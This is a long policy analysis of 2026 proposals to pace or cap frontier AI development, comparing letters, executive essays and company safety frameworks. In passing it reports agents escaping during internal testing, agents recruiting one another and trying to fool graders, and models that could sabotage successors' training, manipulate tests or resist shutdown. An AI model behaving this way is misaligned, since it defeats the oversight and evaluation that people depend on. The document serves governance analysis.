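The careful wording probably helped to attract senior people. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the first names on the list include Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. The marketing firm SmarterX later counted more than 1,300 signers, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic issued official statements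 backing the letter.

Because the request is only for tools, someone who opposes any slowdown today could still sign it. Some signers asked for more in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

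### Pachocki's September essay

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established", and he wanted governments to make international coordination on AI development a top priority (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). A safety bar is a standard that a developer must meet before going further. Pachocki was therefore describing a sequence in which each company slows down voluntarily until a common conditional limit can take over.

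Pachocki also promised, in a passage that Pedro (2026) reposted, that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he believed that broader interventions were required. The words "as needed" leave the judgement to OpenAI, and Pachocki named no capability level at which it would stop. The company did stop training two weeks later, so the promise had some substance, but it did so after an agent had escaped.

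Pachocki also says, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that developers can steer the direction of progress, and that so far they have mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement. If that is right, a company could reduce the risk by changing what it works on, which AI Impacts counts as a form of slowing down. The companies do not emphasise this option in any of their later proposals.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

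Amodei published a fuller plan six days after Pachocki's essay. He said pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His definition is broader than the one above because it also makes a company's progress conditional on an evaluator's confirmation.

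Amodei set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team continuing access, close to that of an employee, so that it can check the company's practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult.
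3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as these can be verified.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. The second step would slow the industry down. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. He expected coordination to provide that time without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

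In his November essay, Amodei turned from steps that companies might take to legislation, proposing five principles for a law. The first three would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators, mainly so that regulators and the public can see what a company is doing. The fourth is a speed limit on how far AI takes over the work of building AI, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The fifth concerns the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

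Amodei still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but does not accept that the industry can restrain itself. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns cannot be aligned with his financial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. He also doubts Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because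 bank supervisors can rely on serious government penalties.

Karpf's suspicion is reasonable, since a slower pace tends to favor whoever is ahead. It fits less well with the fact that companies behind Anthropic supported Amodei, because they would have more to lose from a rule that kept every company in its current position. The objection about penalties is stronger, and Amodei partly conceded it when he moved from voluntary steps in September to legislation in November.

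### OpenAI's two principles

By early October, some people in the industry were discussing a cap on capability itself. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes an "emerging push" to limit how smart a language model can be. The idea was a main topic at The Curve, an annual Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders.

Pachocki made the idea more specific on 22 November, when he called for common limits based on perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on common ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

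Eight days later Altman and Brockman made this company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment", which they give as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They propose two principles:

1. "There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people."
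2. Before a developer passes each new capability threshold, it should have to show that it has "sufficient safeguards".

The second principle is a series of conditional limits in the sense used here. The first principle is more unusual because its limit depends on people as well as machines. Constantin reports that this limit could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A model that is over the limit today might be acceptable unchanged in ten years if people have become better at supervising it.

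Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say where it should lie. They also did not name anyone to check compliance, set a penalty for breaking the rules or give the companies a deadline to agree. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, because an "evolving" limit without a number can always be raised to just above the next model. But it understates the second principle, which would stop a company whose safeguards failed, provided that someone else set the threshold and judged the evidence, and neither arrangement is in place yet.

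### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate start | At least six months, for work on shared safety protocols | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Research related to a dangerous capability | A model fails a set of tests | Precautions that meet safety thresholds | Developers, a shared auditor or the law, depending on the version |
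| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it seeks the means to pace automated AI development | Not stated | Not stated | An international effort with US support |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Scaling at maximum speed | Inadequate alignment and monitoring | Shared safety bars | Each company at first, then governments |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | The rate of unchecked progress, including self-improvement | Capabilities outrunning safety work | Enough time for safety work, with outside confirmation | Companies and democratic governments, through legislation |
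| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Capability relative to people | Reaching an agreed threshold | Evidence of sufficient safeguards | Labs by agreement, with society setting the ultimate extent |

Over three years, the proposals moved from fixed time limits to conditions. Conditions are easier for a company to accept because it can hope to meet them quickly. But a condition such as "sufficient safeguards" is harder to specify than a six-month limit, because it needs a definition, a test and someone to judge whether it has been met.

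### What the other leaders have said

Altman's public position changed within weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself against new capabilities, Axios reported in July. When Amodei published his plan in September, Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators.

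Altman has also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to Stanciuc. This is in tension with an appeal for joint limits, but the two are compatible if a company keeps to a minimum standard whatever happens and goes further when others do. A Lawfare article on competition law quotes a similar conditional position from one market-leading developer, which said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

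Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was one of the three rival leaders who endorsed Amodei's call within hours. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, had already named him in her comment on the July letter as a prominent public supporter of the ability to slow down. Sekhon and Legg also signed the letter, so support at Google DeepMind reaches the top of the company, but that support is for having the option to slow down and for a slower pace in general.

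Karpf reports that Musk also responded favourably to Amodei, but Musk's record suggests caution in reading this as a promise. He signed the 2023 letter asking labs to stop training more powerful systems, and less than four months later he announced xAI, a new competitor at the frontier. He may have thought he had to join the race because nobody would stop it, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve.

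The clearest statement from anyone at Meta is Zhao's, though he was speaking for himself. He wrote that frontier labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this will bring unprecedented risks. He called for development "driven by responsibility and thoughtfulness" but did not mention slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was not one of the three leaders who endorsed Amodei's plan on the day it appeared, but Meta did sign the White House accord.

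None of these endorsements commits a company to a particular limit. The rival leaders gave up little by supporting "pacing" in September, because no number existed for determining who had to slow down and by how much.

### Would slowing down have made sense in 2023?

Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". Current models offer an almost endless supply of evidence about how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

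For alignment research, there is a good argument that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Investigators learned from the Hugging Face incident how agents recruit one another, and why they try to fool a grader, by reading what hundreds of agents wrote as they did these things. Researchers could not have obtained that evidence from GPT-4 in 2023, however long its developers had waited. A six-month pause would have ended that autumn, well before anyone had such agents to study.

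The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" answered Amodei's question, and its answer did not depend on studying agents. It called for shared safety protocols, outside audits, regulators dedicated to AI, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Much of this resembles what Amodei now proposes. In July 2026 he signed a letter saying that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. Governments and companies could have started building those tools three years earlier, when a mistake would have done less harm.

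None of this preparation required anyone to stop training. Alaga and Schuett worked out a scheme for coordinated pauses in 2023 while development continued, though the companies did not adopt it, and governments could have written audit rules in the meantime. It is impossible to know whether a pause would have focused attention on this work or been spent in argument. The case against the 2023 pause is therefore sound where it concerns experiments on models, but much weaker as a case against having used those years to prepare.

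Waiting until models are worth studying also leaves little time before they become dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say that agents able to automate hours-long software tasks emerged in 2025. They say Anthropic discovered in March 2026 that a model could hack at the level of a nation state, and that OpenAI's agents first attacked other companies in July. By that account, the useful evidence arrived at most about a year and a half before the first serious incident. Amodei forecasts that a swarm could take over the internet in six to twelve months, which is less than the year or two he hopes to gain.

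People who want a full stop do not think a little more time would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In *The Problem*, his MIRI colleagues Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others (2025) argue that AI does not stop improving at the human level, that superintelligent systems would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building them with anything like current methods is human extinction. They conclude that only "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe.

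Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, made a related objection to an essay Amodei published in June. Amadori argued that survival requires global restrictions on the development of powerful AI, and that restricting its deployment is not enough. Amodei's September plan partly meets this objection, because the embedded evaluators would examine training as well as finished models. It does not meet the demand for global restrictions, because Amodei would have the democracies begin without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

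Amodei and his critics at MIRI agree on more than their conclusions suggest. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and the critics believe that superintelligence already cannot be built safely with today's methods. They disagree about how much a year or two of research on current models could change. If alignment can be solved through careful study, as Amodei expects, pacing could be enough. Otherwise, pacing would only delay the danger, while a conditional limit would stay in place until safeguards passed an honest test.

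## What companies' own safety policies already promise

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry should show "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold. Companies had been setting similar rules for themselves since 2023, when METR introduced the idea and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that predates the 2026 revisions lists twelve developers that had published one.

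In its safety policy, a company names a capability it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and promises certain safeguards for any model above the threshold. The company writes these commitments itself and also decides whether it has met them.

### A threshold in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

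Astra was the first model to reach the upper level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work involving the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating delayed some work and tightened the conditions for the rest, but it did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, because the company judged its own safeguards good enough.

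Outsiders had already questioned how OpenAI applied its Critical threshold. At the time of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune reported that one possible explanation was that Critical required a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. The rating mattered because the agents escaped during internal testing, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development only for models rated Critical.

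### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling and the trend seeming likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

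Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would give a gain of 81 times. Anthropic compares the actual rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

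In July 2026 Anthropic ruled out one way of meeting this second test. If AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress run out, so that the overall pace stays level, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, reasoning that the level trend might continue. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but it means AI could be doing much of the research, with less and less human oversight, before the threshold applied.

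Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company says it will keep complete logs of critical AI development work and have AI search them for misconduct by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and stronger internal attacks on its safeguards. It will report publicly on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

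These promises now apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend.

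Acting on expectations has a clear advantage, because measurements show that progress has sped up only after the research responsible has happened. Anthropic admits that it has missed an acceleration this way before. But it did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot judge the forecast.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is much easier to reach. A model meets it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by a generation's worth of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI would halt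 further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, a stronger promise than Anthropic's.

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines those safeguards. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI listed no outside evaluators when it released GPT-5.5. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI alone would judge whether it had gone too far towards building an automated AI researcher, which *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists among the company's main goals.

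Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. "Critical" here marks the point where special precautions begin, whereas OpenAI uses it for the upper of two levels. In the 2025 version, a model reached one of the levels for AI research if it could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost. It reached another if its use had substantially accelerated AI progress. Reaching a level calls for tighter security and precautions before deployment, and Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly strong security for these two. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, kept critical levels for AI research.

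Meta and xAI do not treat automated AI research as a separate risk area. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows a European Union code of practice and also includes loss of control. If Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, agreed to a joint limit on automated research, they would be accepting a kind of rule that they have not set for themselves.

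### Thresholds for loss of control

All five companies' published rules mention loss of control, but the thresholds are vaguer and trigger less. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For now the company mainly has in mind models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

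Above this threshold, Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that developers in general go further and make a strong case that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

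OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes hiding capabilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and resisting shutdown only as "research" categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI studies these abilities but sets no High or Critical level for them that would trigger safeguards. It does set risk tiers for loss of control in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union.

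In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had critical levels for misalignment, which covered models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. In version 3.1, the company merged misalignment with AI research and created a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version better overall but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

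Meta added its section on loss of control in April 2026, along with public Safety & Preparedness Reports on its models. Loss of control was already one of two main categories in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). An earlier xAI framework, from August 2025, allowed deployment of a model if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This threshold is easy to check but gives little assurance, because a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass, and the test does not measure whether anyone could stop the model if it misbehaved.

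### Two companies test the same model

Suppose two companies use identical copies of a model for their research and get identical results. Company A has a simplified version of Anthropic's threshold, which it crosses when progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. Company B has a simplified version of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which it crosses when progress is at least five times as fast as in 2024. In 2024, both took 20 weeks to produce a new generation of models.

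| | Weeks per generation without AI's help | Weeks with it | Company A's verdict | Company B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little has changed since 2024 except AI's help | 20 | 7 | Crossed: 2.9 times as fast | Not crossed: 2.9 times the 2024 pace |
| More chips have also sped up research | 7 | 4 | Not crossed: 1.75 times as fast | Crossed: 5 times the 2024 pace |

In the first row, A reports that it has crossed a serious threshold, while B truthfully reports that it has not. An investor or a government might conclude that A had built the more dangerous model. The verdicts are reversed in the second row because A leaves out progress from extra chips and B counts it. Choosing the stricter threshold would not solve this, since neither is stricter in every case.

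The consequences differ too. In the first row, A must improve its logging and submit to outside review, but may keep going. In the second row, B must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, while A has no new duties and can overtake it.

A common limit would give both companies the same baseline, number and consequence. If they agreed not to go faster than twice the pace without AI's help until a stated safeguard worked, both would have to stop in the case in the first row, and neither would in the second. Each company could still train its models in its own way, choose its own products, hold back a model that was under the limit, and set stricter rules for itself on anything from biological weapons to cyberattacks.

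They would also need someone to settle close calls, because even with a single threshold, people can disagree about whether a company has crossed it. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. In Anthropic's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times for a factor of 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. A company has little reason to decide a close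 call against itself when its competitors are free to carry on.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a promise to stop. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were still well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

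On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to carry out its plans regardless of what its competitors do, but writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's stated reason is a "collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

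Once AI research is largely automated, the recommendations call for a developer to make a strong case that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. That includes a team backed by a leading state and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

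Under a joint regime, Anthropic would set the required level of security according to the strongest likely attackers outside the regime. Companies inside it would not have to protect their models from one another, so some safeguards could become cheaper as more developers joined.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". On his account, the old promise was never as firm as many readers thought, because the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions even warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

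That correction is fair, but the change was still substantial. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that Anthropic had previously presented some of the new recommendations as unilateral commitments. A company that breaks a commitment has to explain itself, even if it reserved the right to break it, but under the new policy Anthropic can go ahead without meeting its recommendations and break no commitment.

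The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was struggling to show that it had not reached it. The old threshold concerned AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic switched to a threshold that requires AI to replace the entire research staff or double the pace of progress. The threshold for sabotage partly makes up for the change, since crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case about misaligned models.

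Anthropic says it found detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a system is safe. The protection this gives depends on the quality of the argument. In its first attempt, the February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the danger of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR reviewed that section and wrote, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR could say so publicly, which is a benefit of the new system, but its disagreement did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

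In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause when its policy did not require it to. Its partial pauses later in the year suggest that it may be more cautious than its policy requires, but competitors cannot rely on voluntary pauses.

### What the policies say about rivals

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. They refer to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no other developer is close to having one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that case, it will match their safeguards and delay development until it has done so. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at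 a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but will not necessarily slow down.

Neither promise to delay covers the most worrying situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its rivals are not all careful. Anthropic may well be in this position now. It expects to cross the threshold, and OpenAI and others are close enough that it could hardly claim clear evidence of a lasting lead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

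OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

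The news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) presented the clause as a sign of growing pressure to release models quickly. The clause makes some sense for misuse, because refusing dangerous help protects fewer people if anyone can already get it from a rival's model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second company's agents can escape and do damage however many others have already escaped. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out an adjustment in that case, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it does.

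A much older promise, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, goes further than any of these. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, could become a race without time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

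If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one fewer competitor, which usually makes a disaster less likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI would have to conclude that a rival was ahead, was likely to succeed soon, and shared OpenAI's values. These are all matters of opinion, and a company that believes in its own approach will seldom decide that a rival should win. The charter also doesn't cover the case where two careful projects are equally advanced. In December 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, although both companies' leaders expected AI to be building its own successors soon.

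Google DeepMind has been the most explicit about the need for wide adoption. In its 2025 framework, it stated that certain safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers apply them, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. For example, if five companies have similar models and one has weak security, thieves will target that company, and the other four companies' heavy spending on security will have little effect. Google DeepMind therefore presented its recommended security levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and added that its own practices might exceed them.

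Meta's earlier framework took competitors into account indirectly, by setting thresholds according to how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A competitor's release could therefore lower the risk rating of an unchanged Meta model, because the help it offered would no longer be unique. In the same framework, Meta plainly promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk.

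### How a shared limit would fit with these policies

A shared limit could serve as a floor that company policies add to. Existing law already works somewhat like this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the company's approach to specific legal obligations, while OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and says that its internal practices go beyond the law. The law also seems to have made a difference, since OpenAI sets tiers for loss of control in the *Frontier Governance Framework* and not in the older Preparedness Framework. But existing laws mostly require each company to assess and manage risks in its own way, and they do not set a shared limit on capability.

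Outright replacement of these policies is less likely. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. The companies would no longer make the final decision, but each would still have to run the tests, build the safeguards and write the arguments. A limit on one measure, such as the pace of automated research, would also leave out most of the dangers that the policies cover. OpenAI announced in August that it needed an approach beyond its current framework, but it planned to develop the framework further, not abandon it.

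Companies could also write the shared limit into their own policies as a trigger. Anthropic's commitments about competitors are already close to this. They apply only when Anthropic has strong evidence about other developers' safeguards, which is hard to get while each company tests its own models by its own standards. A common test would supply that evidence, and Anthropic's promise to match its rivals or delay could then take effect without being rewritten. The weakness is that the promise depends on all the other developers, so a single one that failed the test or refused to take it would release Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on policy proposals that would deal with the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models.

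A shared limit could also become an excuse to weaken internal rules. A company under pressure to release a model could argue that the model is below the industry's limit and therefore safe enough. The policies' history gives some grounds for concern. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its next level of security had to withstand, eight days before it first put that level into effect. It explained that the models in question did not warrant protection against those insiders. That may be true, but a company that edits its rules just before they apply is hard to hold to them. On the other hand, Anthropic tightened the definition of its threshold for automated research in July 2026 and still announced four months later that it had met the threshold.

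So far, the companies have cited the absence of shared rules as a reason to keep their commitments flexible. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments because others might not follow, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved the right to do less if their rivals did less. A shared limit would remove that justification for whatever it covered. Anthropic also requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who help choose the board, if it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' systems pose similar dangers. It must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. An industry agreement could go further and forbid members to lower their own standards when they join.

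## Limits on how well a model predicts text

Developers can share a limit only if they all measure how close they are to it in the same way. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. A lower loss means better prediction, so developers who adopted a limit of 0.70 would be agreeing not to train a model whose loss fell below that number.

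### How researchers calculate loss

A language model assigns its probabilities to tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. A researcher looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the whole text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the *n* correct tokens, then

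loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is why researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

Suppose a model is predicting the text of a computer program and has reached the word "return". The programmer wrote "return total / count", so four tokens remain, counting the end of the line as one.

| Correct next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
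|---|---|---|
| total | 50% | 0.69 |
| / | 10% | 2.30 |
| count | 80% | 0.22 |
| end of line | 90% | 0.11 |

The last column adds up to 3.32, so the loss is 0.83 and the perplexity is about 2.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the division sign, because the model predicted that the program would return the total. A better model might have inferred from earlier lines that the program calculates an average and given the division sign a probability of 60%, which would have reduced the loss to 0.38. Predicting text well can therefore require some understanding of what the text is about.

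The calculation also shows how far the text can be compressed. An ideal compression program would need about 4.8 bits to store the four tokens using the first model's probabilities, and about 2.2 bits using the second model's.

Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training, since a model could otherwise repeat what it had memorised. They test the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning can change the score.

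### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out text from its own code. The company had privately tracked its models' perplexity since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

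overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a model with a loss of 0.69 would give it about 50%.

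OpenAI's progress was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but almost entirely through training done after pretraining. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model is even further ahead.

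Pachocki's main argument for using loss is that surprising new capabilities mostly emerge when models get better at compression. He also thinks it would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". A limit on loss applies to the finished pretrained model, so nobody has to decide how much of the work AI did. As an example of a requirement for passing the first limit, Pachocki says developers might have to develop a successor to the tools that monitor chains of thought (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

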